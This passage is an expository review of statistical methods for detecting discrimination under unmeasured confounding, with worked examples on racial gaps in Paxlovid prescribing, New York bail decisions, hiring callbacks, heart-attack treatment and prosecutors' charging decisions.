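- within each group, the patients who would die without the drug have the same mix of X in both periods (covariate stability).

Under the last two assumptions, the risk for each kind of patient and the mix of patients who would die both stay the same between the periods, so the mix of all patients in the group must stay the same too. An auditor could check this. A large change in the patients' ages or illnesses would show that at least one of the assumptions is false.

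Most earlier work adds a fourth assumption, that there is no unmeasured confounding. It means that among patients with the same X, those who get the drug and those who don't would be equally likely to die without it. The treatment rate among those in need is then identified:

P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1, D = 1, G = g) = E[P(T = 1 | X, D = 1) | Y = 1, D = 0, G = g]

An analyst computes it by taking every member of group g who died before the drug existed, finding how often similar patients later received the drug, and averaging those rates. This method fails if doctors respond to unrecorded signs of danger, so Byun and colleagues drop the fourth assumption and compute bounds instead.

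### From 100 patients to a general formula

Suppose that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and that doctors treat 50. At most 50 of the 90 patients in need received treatment. At least 40 did, because at most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway. The treatment rate among those in need is therefore between 44% and 56%, whatever the doctors knew about their patients.

In general, let p be the share of patients who receive treatment and q the share who would die without it. Then

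max(0, (p + q − 1) / q) ≤ treatment rate among those in need ≤ min(1, p / q)

If both p and q are 0.3, the formula gives bounds of 0 and 1, which rule nothing out. Among 100 patients, the 30 who got the drug could be exactly the 30 who needed it, or 30 others.

Patient characteristics can narrow the bounds, because the same counting works within each kind of patient. In this invented example, p and q are still 0.3 overall, but the records show who is frail:

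| | Frail patients | Other patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| People who would die untreated | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| People who receive treatment | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Fewest people in need who could have received treatment | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Most people in need who could have received treatment | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Only six frail patients would survive untreated, so at least three of the nine treatments for frail patients went to people in need. The treatment rate among those in need is now between 10% and 50%. With p(X) and q(X) as the rates for patients with characteristics X, the general bounds are

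lower bound = E[max(0, (p(X) + q(X) − 1) / q(X)) | Y = 1, D = 0]

upper bound = E[min(1, p(X) / q(X)) | Y = 1, D = 0]

Each bound is an average over the patients who died before the drug existed. The upper bound is useful only if some kinds of patient are less likely to get the drug than to die without it. The lower bound is above zero only if, for some kinds of patient, the chance of getting the drug and the chance of dying without it add up to more than 1.

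### Limiting the strength of the hidden confounder

If the bounds are still too wide, an analyst can assume that doctors' hidden information has only a limited effect on treatment. Byun and colleagues express the limit as a sensitivity parameter γ. Among patients with the same records, let r be the treatment rate of those who would die without the drug and s the rate of those who would survive. The limit is

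1/γ ≤ s / r ≤ γ

If γ is 1, survivors and patients in need are equally likely to get the drug, and there is no hidden confounding. If γ is 1.5, survivors could be anywhere from two thirds to 1.5 times as likely to get it as patients in need.

The overall treatment rate for patients with the same records is a weighted average of the two:

p = q × r + (1 − q) × s

The limit says that s is at least r/γ and at most γ × r. Substituting these values for s and solving for r gives

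p / (q + γ(1 − q)) ≤ r ≤ p / (q + (1 − q)/γ)

When p and q are both 0.3 and γ is 1.5, the lower bound is 0.3/1.35, or about 0.22, and the upper bound is 0.3/0.767, or about 0.39. The data alone allowed anything from 0 to 1. In the full method, the analyst uses the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound for each kind of patient, then averages as before.

With many characteristics, the rates have to be estimated with fitted models. Byun and colleagues correct the resulting errors with influence functions, as in the intensive care study. They tested the method on simulated data in which the true γ was 1.5. Over 100 trials, the corrected bounds contained the true rate more often than the uncorrected ones. But they gave the method the correct γ, which would be unknown in real data.

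### Black, White and Asian patients in the national records

Byun and colleagues used real data from the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which pools electronic records from 76 American centres. They selected outpatients who had tested positive, were eligible for Paxlovid and took no medicine that would make it dangerous. This left 87,584 patients from before the drug was available and 77,412 from afterwards. They excluded centres that treated fewer than 10% of patients, in case those centres were failing to record prescriptions.

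The last column of the table applies the formulas for γ to the two group rates alone, ignoring all other characteristics.

| Group | Share who received Paxlovid | Share who died before it was available | Treatment rate among those in need if γ = 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 12.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% to 14.1% |
| Black patients | 8.1% | 1.7% | 7.3% to 9.0% |
| Asian patients | 15.7% | 1.0% | 14.1% to 17.4% |

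Black patients had the highest death rate before the drug became available and the lowest treatment rate afterward. Without a limit on hidden confounding, however, the bounds are uninformative. Of every 100,000 White patients, about 1,200 would die untreated and 12,700 received the drug, so doctors could have treated anywhere from none to all of the patients in need.

With a limit on hidden confounding, the full analysis shows a difference. Its 95% confidence intervals for Black and White patients don't overlap for any γ up to 1.11, and those for Black and Asian patients don't overlap for any γ up to 1.21. If hidden confounding is within these limits, then among patients in need, Black patients received Paxlovid less often than White and Asian patients. Calculated from the group rates alone, the thresholds would be about 1.26 and 1.40. The published thresholds are lower because they account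 for sampling error and give more weight to patients who resemble those who died.

An earlier workshop version, *Identifying Inequity in Treatment Allocation* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2023), reported that in every group, at most 53% of the patients who would die without Paxlovid received it. The 2024 paper does not repeat that upper bound, which could not follow from the data alone when so few patients die.

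Because deaths are rare, the bounds with γ are very close to p/γ and p × γ. The earlier records therefore have little effect on the bounds for any one kind of patient. They mainly determine how much each kind of patient counts in the average. In this application, the result is close to an ordinary comparison of treatment rates among older and sicker patients, with a margin for hidden confounding on either side.

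That margin is more conservative than it looks, because the Black and White intervals meet at 1.11 only if hidden need raises a Black patient's chance of treatment by 11% and lowers a White patient's by about as much. If hidden need affected only one group, it would have to change that group's chance by a factor of about 1.23. If it changed both groups' chances by the same factor, the ratio between them would stay the same, however large the factor.

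### Is diabetes a good benchmark?

γ can't be estimated from data, so it's hard to judge whether 1.11 is large. Byun and colleagues compare it with the influence on treatment of diabetes, a recorded characteristic that greatly raises the risk of severe COVID-19. They trained a model to predict who received Paxlovid, switched each patient's recorded diabetes status, and compared the predictions before and after. The largest ratio was 1.09. They conclude that the disparities are real unless some hidden confounder influences treatment more than diabetes does.

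The margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is small. The 1.11 allows for sampling error, but the 1.09 has no confidence interval, so the order of the two could easily be due to chance. The comparison with Asian patients, at 1.21, has a larger margin.

The benchmark is too strict in one respect. A hidden condition that changes the chance of treatment by 9% usually produces a γ much closer to 1, because some patients in need don't have the condition and some patients not in need do. If 60% of patients in need and 20% of other patients had such a condition, γ would be about 1.04.

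The more serious problem is the choice of diabetes as the benchmark. Diabetes affects the risk of death, but the benchmark measures its influence on treatment, which was small. Other characteristics had far more influence. In Bhatia and colleagues' counts for a later group of N3C patients, 35% of those aged 65 or over received Paxlovid, compared with 13% of those under 25. A hidden variable that influenced treatment as much as age did could easily overturn the result.

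Vaccination is one plausible hidden variable, since it is not among the seven health characteristics that Byun and colleagues adjusted for (age, diabetes, obesity and four diseases of the heart, lungs and blood vessels). At nine N3C centres with reliable vaccination records, Bhatia and colleagues found that 29.1% of vaccinated patients and 14.1% of unvaccinated patients received Paxlovid. If unvaccinated patients were also twice as likely to die without the drug, about 22.5% of the patients in need would have received it, compared with 25% of the others. Vaccination alone would then make γ about 1.11, which is enough to use up the whole margin between Black and White patients.

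Confounding by vaccination probably would not erase the disparity. Vaccinated patients of both races were presumably less likely to die and more likely to get the drug, so the confounding would run in the same direction in both groups. But this argument depends on how vaccination works, which the comparison with diabetes doesn't establish.

A fuller benchmark would also cover the hidden cause's effect on the outcome. Shen and colleagues used one in their study of parental support and found that, to hide a large benefit, a cause would have to be as unevenly spread as family conflict or school safety and have over four times the impact. They also warn against relying on such an analysis alone to decide whether confounding exists.

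### Did the risk of death stay the same?

The assumption of stable baseline risk is doubtful for COVID-19. Between the two periods, the Omicron variants replaced earlier ones, and more people had immunity from vaccines or past infections. Before Paxlovid was available, the share of patients who died ranged from 1.0% to 1.7% across the three groups. In the later N3C data, Bhatia and colleagues estimate that 0.3% of patients would have died within 28 days without the drug. The two studies chose their patients differently, but a difference this large suggests that the risk fell.

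A general fall in risk changes the result very little. If the White death rate in the table were 0.3% instead of 1.2%, the lower bound on White patients' treatment rate would still be 11.5%, because when deaths are this rare, their exact rate has little effect on γ.

A change in who was dying would matter more, because the analysis weights patients by the characteristics of people who died in the earlier period. If vaccines saved most of the middle-aged patients and deaths became concentrated among the very old, those weights would be wrong. If Black and White patients over 80 also received Paxlovid at similar rates, the true gap among patients in need would be smaller than the estimate.

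### Tests, clinics and video calls

A gap in treatment among patients in need does not show that doctors made biased decisions. Suppose a clinic's laboratory takes three days to return test results, so many patients miss the five-day limit. If the delay equally affects patients who would die and patients who would recover, it creates no confounding in the sense of γ. The method would correctly report a low treatment rate among those in need, caused by poor access. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that access explains part of the national gap, since people in poor counties where most residents are Black, Hispanic or Native American are less likely to have a treatment site nearby.

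Bromley-Dulfano and Barnett (2025), in *Racial Inequities and Access to COVID-19 Treatment*, studied the routes to a prescription among 201,964 patients in one large New England health system who tested positive between January 2022 and January 2024. Doctors ordered Paxlovid or molnupiravir, another antiviral pill, for 31.7% of White patients, 21.0% of Black patients and 21.9% of Latino patients. The table shows how much of each gap three features of the medical encounter explained.

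| | Gap between Black and White patients | Gap between Latino and White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Type of COVID-19 test | 21% | 23% |
| Virtual care (phone, video or messages) | 5% | 8% |
| Clinic | 27% | 8% |
| All three | 53% | 39% |

Black and Latino patients were less likely to have a rapid test at home or in a clinic, which brings a diagnosis sooner, and less likely to get care remotely. Rapid test use was 25 percentage points lower in the quarter of clinics with the largest share of Black and Latino patients than in the quarter with the smallest share.

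The percentages come from the Gelbach decomposition. For each factor, it multiplies the difference between the groups by the factor's estimated effect on prescribing when all the other factors are in the model. The results add up to the explained part of the gap and do not depend on the order of the factors. Bromley-Dulfano and Barnett also added factors to the model in stages, which gives a rather different impression. Age, illness, insurance, vaccination, language and timing reduced the gap for Black patients from 10.8 points to 3.3. Adding the three features of the encounter removed another 2.7 points, only a quarter of the original gap, and left 0.6. For Latino patients, no gap remained before these three features were added.

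If the estimated effects are causal, the first calculation shows what a health system would gain by giving every group the same tests, virtual care and clinics. The second shows how much these things add to the gap among patients who are alike in age, vaccination and other such factors. But the effect of test type may not be causal, because doctors may be more likely to record a positive home test when they have decided to prescribe.

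National data on older patients fit the access explanation less well. Wilcock, Kissler and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Risk and Outpatient Therapy Utilization for COVID-19 in the Medicare Population*, studied 20 million people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In 2022, 3.0% of Black members and 6.4% of White members received an outpatient treatment for COVID-19. Yet the two groups had similar rates of recorded tests (33.8% and 32.9%) and of ordinary medical visits for COVID-19 (10.5% and 10.8%). The adjusted gap in treatment was 2.25 percentage points, and comparing patients within the same primary care practice reduced it only to 2.04. Medical reasons to avoid Paxlovid did not explain the pattern either.

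Wilcock and colleagues suggest that patients' preferences, late visits and doctors' willingness to prescribe may all contribute. Their results are consistent with a narrower access problem, in which a patient sees doctors regularly but doesn't know to take a home test and phone for a prescription the same day. Equal rates of recorded testing can't rule this out, because Medicare claims don't record most home tests.

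They also sorted members into five equal groups by predicted risk of dying from COVID-19. The highest-risk group received the least treatment, at 4.9%, compared with 7.5% in the lowest-risk group. They estimate that distributing the same amount of Paxlovid in proportion to risk would have prevented about 16,500 deaths in 2022, with a range of 9,700 to 27,100 under other assumptions. The treatment rates cover all members, infected or not, so they do not translate directly into γ, but they make it plausible that hidden need could lower a patient's chance of treatment by more than 10%.

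### Patients without a positive test

The N3C analysis covers only people with a positive test on record. Suppose 10% of Black patients who need Paxlovid and test positive receive it, but only half of all Black patients who need it get tested. Then at most 5% of all Black patients who need Paxlovid receive it, unless doctors also prescribe it to people without tests. If White patients were more likely to get tested, the analysis would understate the disparity.

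But doctors often prescribe Paxlovid without a recorded test. In the New England data, about 39,400 patients had a prescription and no test result, compared with 60,000 who had a prescription after a positive test. Wilcock and colleagues found that 41% of treated White patients had no COVID-19 diagnosis on file around the time of treatment, against 32% of treated Black patients. Leaving these people out removes a larger share of treated White patients than of treated Black patients, which also makes the gap look smaller.

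Home tests could have the opposite effect. If positive home tests are recorded mainly when a doctor prescribes Paxlovid, untreated people who tested positive at home will often be missing from the data. White patients use home tests more than Black patients do, so this would inflate White patients' recorded treatment rate more. No value of γ accounts for these problems, because γ describes confounding among the patients in the data. The method of Fawkes and colleagues could be a starting point for a fuller analysis, since its sensitivity parameter can be the share of people missing from the data.

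### Other ways to obtain bounds

An analyst without records from before the drug was available can use the patients who didn't get it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) limits how far the average outcome can differ between people whom decision-makers select and similar people whom they don't. Byun and colleagues, who cite an earlier version by Rambachan and Coston, instead limit how far the chance of treatment can differ.

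The alternative is easy to apply to a drug like Paxlovid. Suppose doctors treat 2,000 of 10,000 patients, and 80 of the other 8,000 die, a rate of 1%. An analyst might assume that the treated patients' risk of death without the drug would have been between half and twice that rate, or 0.5% to 2%. Between 10 and 40 of them would then have died without it. The treatment rate among those in need is therefore between 10/90 and 40/120, or 11% to 33%.

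This approach uses deaths from the same period as the prescriptions, so changes in the virus between periods don't matter. It requires reliable outcomes for untreated patients, and the bounds are only as reliable as the assumed range of 0.5% to 2%. Doctors may find this range easier to judge than γ, because it concerns how sick their patients are. Rambachan and colleagues recommend basing the limit on knowledge of the field or the study's design.

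Newer methods try to avoid choosing a limit. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) derives bounds from the propensity score, which is the chance of treatment given a patient's characteristics. If 87% of similar patients go untreated, what would happen without the drug is unknown only for the other 13%. The method works for outcomes such as income or blood pressure as well as for deaths. But when about 1% of patients die, unknown outcomes for 13% of patients make the death rate without the drug very uncertain.

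*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* computes bounds by searching through the causal models that fit the data. The search is feasible because a hidden variable with a limited number of values can reproduce everything that matters for the calculation, so the limit adds no assumption. The bounds usually widen as the analyst assumes less about the causal graph. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) extends the search to bounds on harm along particular causal paths.

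None of these methods can narrow the bounds for Paxlovid much without more information about which patients doctors chose to treat. Such information is easier to get when people are randomly assigned to decision-makers, because the decision-makers then see similar people and differ mainly in how readily they say yes.

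## Bail in New York City: using the chance assignment of judges

In New York City, a defendant sees a bail judge soon after arrest. In a hearing that usually lasts a few minutes, the judge decides whether the defendant goes free until trial or waits in jail. Judges work shifts on a rotating calendar, so people who come to the same courtroom at the same time of year get a strict or lenient judge more or less by chance. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses this to estimate how many jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble if released, which courts don't record.

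Bail judges are supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. Let Y\* be 1 for a defendant who would commit misconduct if free, and let μ be the share of all defendants for whom this is true. Arnold and colleagues compare the release rates of White and Black defendants with the same Y\*:

Δ₀ = P(release | White, Y\* = 0) − P(release | Black, Y\* = 0)

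Δ₁ = P(release | White, Y\* = 1) − P(release | Black, Y\* = 1)

disparate impact = (1 − μ) × Δ₀ + μ × Δ₁

In American law, a practice has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. Disparate impact is hard to measure in bail decisions because Y\* is observed only for people who are released.

### Adjusting too little and too much

Suppose a judge releases 90% of defendants who would not commit misconduct and 50% of those who would, regardless of race. If 30% of White and 40% of Black defendants would commit misconduct, she releases 78% of White defendants and 74% of Black defendants. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the difference in risk. This is omitted variable bias, and in this example its size is the 40-point difference in release rates between safe and risky defendants times the 10-point difference in risk between White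 and Black defendants.

Adjusting for recorded traits such as criminal history, the natural remedy, can hide disparate impact. Suppose now that the two groups are equally risky, and that 20% of White and 40% of Black defendants have an old conviction that does not predict misconduct. A judge who releases 90% of people without such a conviction and 60% of people with one will release 84% of White and 78% of Black defendants. The whole 6-point gap is disparate impact, but it disappears when an analyst compares people with the same record. Arnold and colleagues call this included variable bias.

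### What the most lenient judges reveal

The method avoids both problems by calculating release rates for a given Y\* directly. For each group, the records show what share of all defendants were released and behaved. Dividing this by the share who would behave if everyone were released gives the release rate among defendants who would behave. The same calculation works for defendants who would commit misconduct. The only missing number is each group's average risk, which is the same for every judge because judges are assigned by chance.

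If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be the average risk. No judge does, but some come close. Suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of a group see misconduct rates of 28%, 31% and 34% among the people they release. The rate rises because lenient judges let out riskier people. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an average risk of 37%.

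Arnold and colleagues started with 1,458,056 arraignments between November 2008 and November 2013. They dropped cases that ended at the first hearing, defendants who were neither Black nor White, and courts and judges with too few cases, which left 595,186 cases and 268 judges. They extended the trend in three ways. The raw gap in release rates between Black and White defendants was 7.2 percentage points, or 6.8 among people in the same court at the same time.

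| How they extended the trend | Risk, White defendants | Risk, Black defendants | Disparate impact | Share of the 6.8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Line fitted mainly to the most lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points | 62% |

They treat the last row as their main result because it is the most cautious. The division step is easy to follow with the overall rates, before any adjustment for court and time:

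| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Went free | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Went free and behaved | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Went free and committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Release rate among people who would behave | 56.3 / 65.4 = 86% | 46.4 / 56.4 = 82% |
| Release rate among people who would not | 20.4 / 34.6 = 59% | 23.1 / 43.6 = 53% |

White defendants do better in both of the last two rows. The weighted average of the two differences is 4.7 points, close to the published 4.2. To close the 4.2-point gap, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year or detain about 2,600 more White defendants. Adjusting for criminal history and type of charge as well would have lowered the estimate to 3.5 points, so some of the disparate impact operates through those traits.

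### How much rests on the extrapolation

The extrapolation rules out a disparate impact of zero, but the records alone don't. For the impact to be zero with White risk at 34.6%, Black risk would have to be 51.6%, which is just inside the range the data allow. About 93% of the Black defendants in jail would then have committed misconduct if released, compared with about 61% of the White defendants in jail, which is hard to believe.

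Even without extending the trend, the lenient judges narrow the possible range of the disparate impact considerably. If a judge releases 90% of a group, Y\* is unknown for only the other 10%, so the group's average risk can vary by at most 10 points. Using such bounds, Arnold and colleagues put the disparate impact between 4 and 7 points with judges who release 90%, and between 2 and 9 points with judges who release 80%. However, these release rates are adjusted statistically, so a judge may count as releasing over 90% when she actually released fewer in a court with unusually risky defendants.

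That adjustment assumes that a judge's leniency relative to her colleagues is the same in every court and season. When Arnold and colleagues let judges change over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to exclude zero. The method also assumes that a judge affects misconduct only by deciding whether to release people. Setting cash bail might change how a released defendant behaves, although earlier studies in similar settings found no sign of this.

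As a check, they applied the same extrapolation to misconduct risk predicted from recorded traits, for which the true average across all defendants is known. The estimates were very close to the true averages for both groups, though the confidence interval for White defendants narrowly missed theirs. This shows that the extrapolation works for recorded risk, and makes it more plausible that it works for the risk that only judges see.

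The outcome measure is also flawed because it includes new arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, Black defendants will look riskier than they are, and the method will understate the disparate impact. Missed court dates depend less on the police, and they were the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider. Counting only missed court dates gave similar results.

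### Equal files and earlier unfairness

In the example of the old convictions, the judge treated people with equal files equally, but the outcome was still unfair. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) distinguishes direct, systemic and total discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group, even though everything else she sees is the same. Systemic discrimination occurs when direct discrimination elsewhere has changed what she sees or what people are able to do. Total discrimination is the whole gap between people who are equally qualified at a starting point the researcher chooses.

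Take 100 equally ill patients from each of groups A and B. A nurse gives each patient a risk score, and a doctor who sees the score decides whom to treat.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 10 | 40 |
| Medium score | 30 | 20 |
| High score | 60 | 40 |
| Patients the doctor treats | 90 (medium and high) | 40 (high only) |

Total discrimination is 50 points. If the doctor used A's rule for everyone, she would treat 60 members of B, and the nurse would still cause a gap of 30 points, which is the systemic part. Starting from B's rule instead makes the systemic part 20 points, because the size of the parts again depends on the order. Retraining the doctor would remove the direct part, but B's patients would still be treated much less often than A's.

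The direction of the discrimination a study finds can depend on where the study starts. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study recommendations for bowel cancer screening. The first gives doctors identical files and finds slight discrimination against White patients. The second has patients tell identical stories to a nurse, who describes White patients' histories in more serious language, and finds slight discrimination against Black patients. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds that doctors recommend screening to White patients much more often, because Black patients less often know their family history. The first economist gets the opposite result because the doctor partly corrects for the nurse's language.

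The bail study takes the third economist's approach, with Y\* in place of cancer. It counts unfairness that reaches the judge through a defendant's file, but not unfairness that makes people more likely to miss court or get arrested again. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, defines discrimination as different treatment of "ostensibly 'equal' agents" and notes that someone has to specify how they are equal.

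Bohren and colleagues also measured the systemic part of discrimination in a hiring experiment, sending fictitious applications to car businesses. Among applicants with no work experience, those with distinctively White names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the gap was 4 points. But experience raised the callback rate by 10 points, and discrimination in the first round of hiring makes it harder for Black applicants to get experience. Bohren and colleagues attribute about half of the total discrimination in the second round to this difference in access to experience. The estimate depends on how many callbacks would lead to jobs, which they worked out from a survey of managers and a count of local vacancies.

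Telling decision-makers about the problem may not be enough. In an experiment reported in an earlier version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) told hiring managers that discrimination had caused the difference in applicants' work experience. The managers still gave lower ratings to the applications with less experience.

### Heart attacks and the benefits of treatment

Doctors' decisions rarely have an outcome as simple as misconduct, but researchers can ask how much good a treatment did. If doctors are prejudiced against a group, they will treat its members only when the benefit is especially large, so the members they treat should gain more than other patients. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces this idea, called the outcome test, to the economist Gary Becker, who wanted to avoid the problem of omitted variables.

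Chandra and Staiger (2010), in *Identifying Provider Prejudice in Healthcare*, applied it to heart attacks. Women and Black patients received less treatment, but those who were treated benefited slightly less than other patients. Prejudice would have led them to benefit more, so Chandra and Staiger found no support for it as the explanation. They suggest that the lower benefits may reflect a higher risk of stroke, delays in seeking care, or doctors who overtreat minorities out of concern for equity and legal liability.

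Treatments that reopen a blocked artery do less good the later they start. A group that lives further from a hospital, or has reason to distrust it, will arrive later and benefit less. Doctors who treat according to benefit will then treat that group less often, even if they are not prejudiced, because of its unequal access to care.

Delay also makes average benefits hard to interpret. Suppose 100 patients in each group have a heart attack, and treatment would prevent the following number of deaths per 100 people treated:

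| Deaths prevented per 100 people treated | Patients in group A | Patients in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (early arrivals) | 80 | 40 |
| 5 (late arrivals) | 10 | 40 |
| 3 (very late arrivals) | 10 | 20 |

If doctors treat everybody, the average benefit is 8.8 in A and 6.6 in B, so an outcome test would suggest that they favour B. If they turn away B's 20 very late arrivals but still treat A's, the average in B rises only to 7.5. The test would still suggest that they favour B, although they now hold B to a stricter standard.

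This is the problem of infra-marginality. The threshold concerns the patients whom a doctor only just decides to treat, but the average includes everyone above it. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a risk above 10% is tested, yet the share of positive results still differs by race. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can also mislead in practice. They propose a threshold test, which estimates each group's distribution of risk and its threshold together.

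Chandra and Staiger had a partial answer, which was to compare patients with the same chance of getting treatment. Let e be the benefit that the records predict and u the extra benefit that only the doctor can see. The doctor treats when e + u exceeds a threshold t. If u is spread in the same way in both groups, then

average benefit among treated patients = t + h(p)

where p is the chance of treatment and h is the same function for everybody. Any difference between patients with equal p must come from t. But unrecorded delay is part of u, and if delays vary more in one group, h differs as well. The test also needs doctors to judge benefits correctly. If they don't realise how late B's patients have come, those patients will gain less than the doctors expected, which can hide a stricter threshold.

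Using a more detailed model of judges' decisions, Arnold and colleagues estimated that 65.1% of the White defendants whom judges only just released would commit misconduct, against 57.6% of the Black ones. This suggests that judges were stricter with Black defendants, although the difference is only about twice its standard error. They also attributed part of the disparate impact to statistical discrimination, in which judges use race or its correlates to predict risk accurately. A judge who discriminated only in this way would pass an outcome test and still release fewer harmless Black defendants than harmless White ones.

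### The decision a person deserved

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to do without both chance assignment and outcomes. Their target is the decision each person deserved on the strength of their actions, efforts or abilities, which they treat as a hidden variable that the actual decision records with errors. They make three main assumptions:

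- among people with the same recorded traits, the deserved decision doesn't depend on group;
- errors run one way, so that nobody in the disadvantaged group gets a favourable decision they didn't deserve, and nobody in the advantaged group misses one they did;
- the records include an auxiliary variable that helps predict the deserved decision but has no effect on how often errors happen.

Let z be 1 or 0 according to the auxiliary variable, and let t_z be the share of people who deserve a yes. Let a be the chance that a deserving member of the disadvantaged group gets a no, and b the chance that an undeserving member of the advantaged group gets a yes. The share of favourable decisions is then

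disadvantaged group: t_z × (1 − a)

advantaged group: t_z + (1 − t_z) × b

With two values of z, this makes four equations with four unknowns. Suppose employers call back 10% of Black applicants with weak résumés and 30% of those with strong ones, and 28% and 64% of the corresponding White applicants. From weak to strong résumés, the Black callback rate triples, so the deserving share must triple. The White refusal rate halves, from 72% to 36%, so the undeserving share must halve. Both conditions hold only if the deserving share is 20% among applicants with weak résumés and 60% among those with strong ones. Employers therefore reject half of the deserving Black applicants and call back 10% of the undeserving White ones.

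Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a well-known experiment with 4,870 fictitious résumés, using résumé quality as the auxiliary variable. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The researchers estimated that 1.61% of decisions were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.85% to 2.36%). Most of the errors were rejections of deserving Black applicants, especially for jobs as sales representatives.

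The 1.61% follows largely from the first two assumptions and the size of the callback gap. Under those assumptions, the gap consists entirely of deserving Black applicants whom employers rejected and undeserving White applicants whom they called back. Each kind of error can occur in only half of the résumés, so the share of wrong decisions must be about half the 3.2-point gap. The auxiliary variable is needed only to divide that share between the two kinds of error.

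That division depends on discrimination being equally common at every level of quality, and the car business experiment suggests that it may not be. Bohren and colleagues' figures imply callback rates of roughly 14% for Black and 27% for White applicants without experience, and 29% and 33% for those with it. With experience as the auxiliary variable, the equations give a deserving share of about 7% among inexperienced applicants. But the assumptions require that employers call back only deserving applicants, and they called back about 14% of the inexperienced Black applicants.

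The first assumption also determines in advance what counts as unfair. If a Black applicant has less experience because earlier employers turned her down, she counts as less deserving under this method. Zhang and colleagues offer a version in which the decision-maker specifies how much extra support the disadvantaged group should get, but that amount can't be estimated from the data.

### Where patients meet doctors by chance

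Arnold and colleagues suggest that their method could be useful for studying medical providers if patients are assigned to them almost at random and the provider's objective is clear and well measured for the people selected. Emergency departments come closest to random assignment. In *Physician Practice Style and Patient Health Outcomes*, Currie, MacLeod and Van Parys (2015) studied heart attack patients in Florida, where the provider on duty must quickly decide how aggressively to treat them. Within the same hospital and year, patients whose providers used invasive procedures more readily had higher costs and better outcomes. An analyst would still need to check that nobody steers the sickest patients to particular doctors.

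Patients aren't assigned to hospitals by chance. According to NBER's *How Hospital Choice Contributes to Racial Disparities in Heart Attack Treatment*, Black heart attack patients in the late 1990s went to hospitals where the typical patient's 30-day survival rate was 1 percentage point lower than at the hospitals White patients used. The difference had shrunk to 0.3 points by the early 2010s. Patients aren't assigned to family doctors or specialists by chance either, because they choose their family doctors and need referrals to see specialists.

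The second condition suits decisions about testing. A doctor who orders a scan for nearly everybody reveals how common a disease is in each group, just as a lenient judge reveals the risk of misconduct. This would help account for untested patients who are recorded as healthy in hospital data. Decisions about treatment require the opposite, a doctor who treats almost no one, because an analyst can learn whether a patient would have died without treatment only if she goes untreated. An emergency department should not have such a doctor, and without one, an analyst can only calculate bounds like those for Paxlovid.

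Even in an emergency department, assignment is by chance only among the patients who arrive. The data leave out people who stayed at home with chest pain or died on the way. The bail study has the same limit, because it compares only people whom the police chose to arrest.

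## Prosecutors' charging decisions: what it means to change race alone

The police also decide whose files reach a prosecutor. The prosecutor reads the officer's report on an arrest and chooses whether to press charges. On a simple definition, she discriminates if she would have chosen differently had the arrested person been of another race and everything else been the same. The direct effects at Berkeley and in intensive care rest on the same idea. But it is unclear what "everything else" should include, and some scholars deny that this kind of comparison is about race.

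### Race as the prosecutor perceives it

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) ask what would happen if someone replaced the word "white" with "Black" in the officer's report before the prosecutor read it. They study the effect of the prosecutor's perception of race, which comes after the arrest and which an experimenter could alter. This lets them avoid asking what it would take to change a person's race.

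Let Y(Black) be 1 if the prosecutor would charge an arrested person if the file described them as Black, and let Y(white) be 1 if she would charge the same person if it described them as white. The effect is the average of Y(Black) − Y(white) among arrested people. It corresponds closely to disparate treatment, which in American law means acting from prejudice or another discriminatory motive.

Without an experiment, an analyst can compare arrested people whose files have the same recorded contents X:

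Σ_x [P(charge | Black, X = x) − P(charge | white, X = x)] × P(X = x)

All of these probabilities are for arrested people. The formula requires that there be both Black and white people among those arrested at every value of X. It also requires a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. This means that, among arrested people with the same X, those the prosecutor perceives as Black and those she perceives as white would face charges equally often if their files stated the same race.

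This condition can hold even when arrests are biased. A person's race and behaviour both affect whether an officer makes an arrest, so arrest is a collider, and the Black people in the files may have behaved differently from the white people. But the prosecutor in this example never saw the behaviour. She has only the officer's account and the criminal record, so two people with the same account and record look the same to her, even if they behaved differently. Adjusting for the whole file therefore blocks the path that the arrest opened.

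Gaebler and colleagues checked this with simulated data in which officers were biased in both their arrests and their reports. When the analyst had the reports, her 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When she didn't, the intervals contained it at most 30% of the time, and she underestimated the prosecutors' bias.

### Charges after 25,918 arrests

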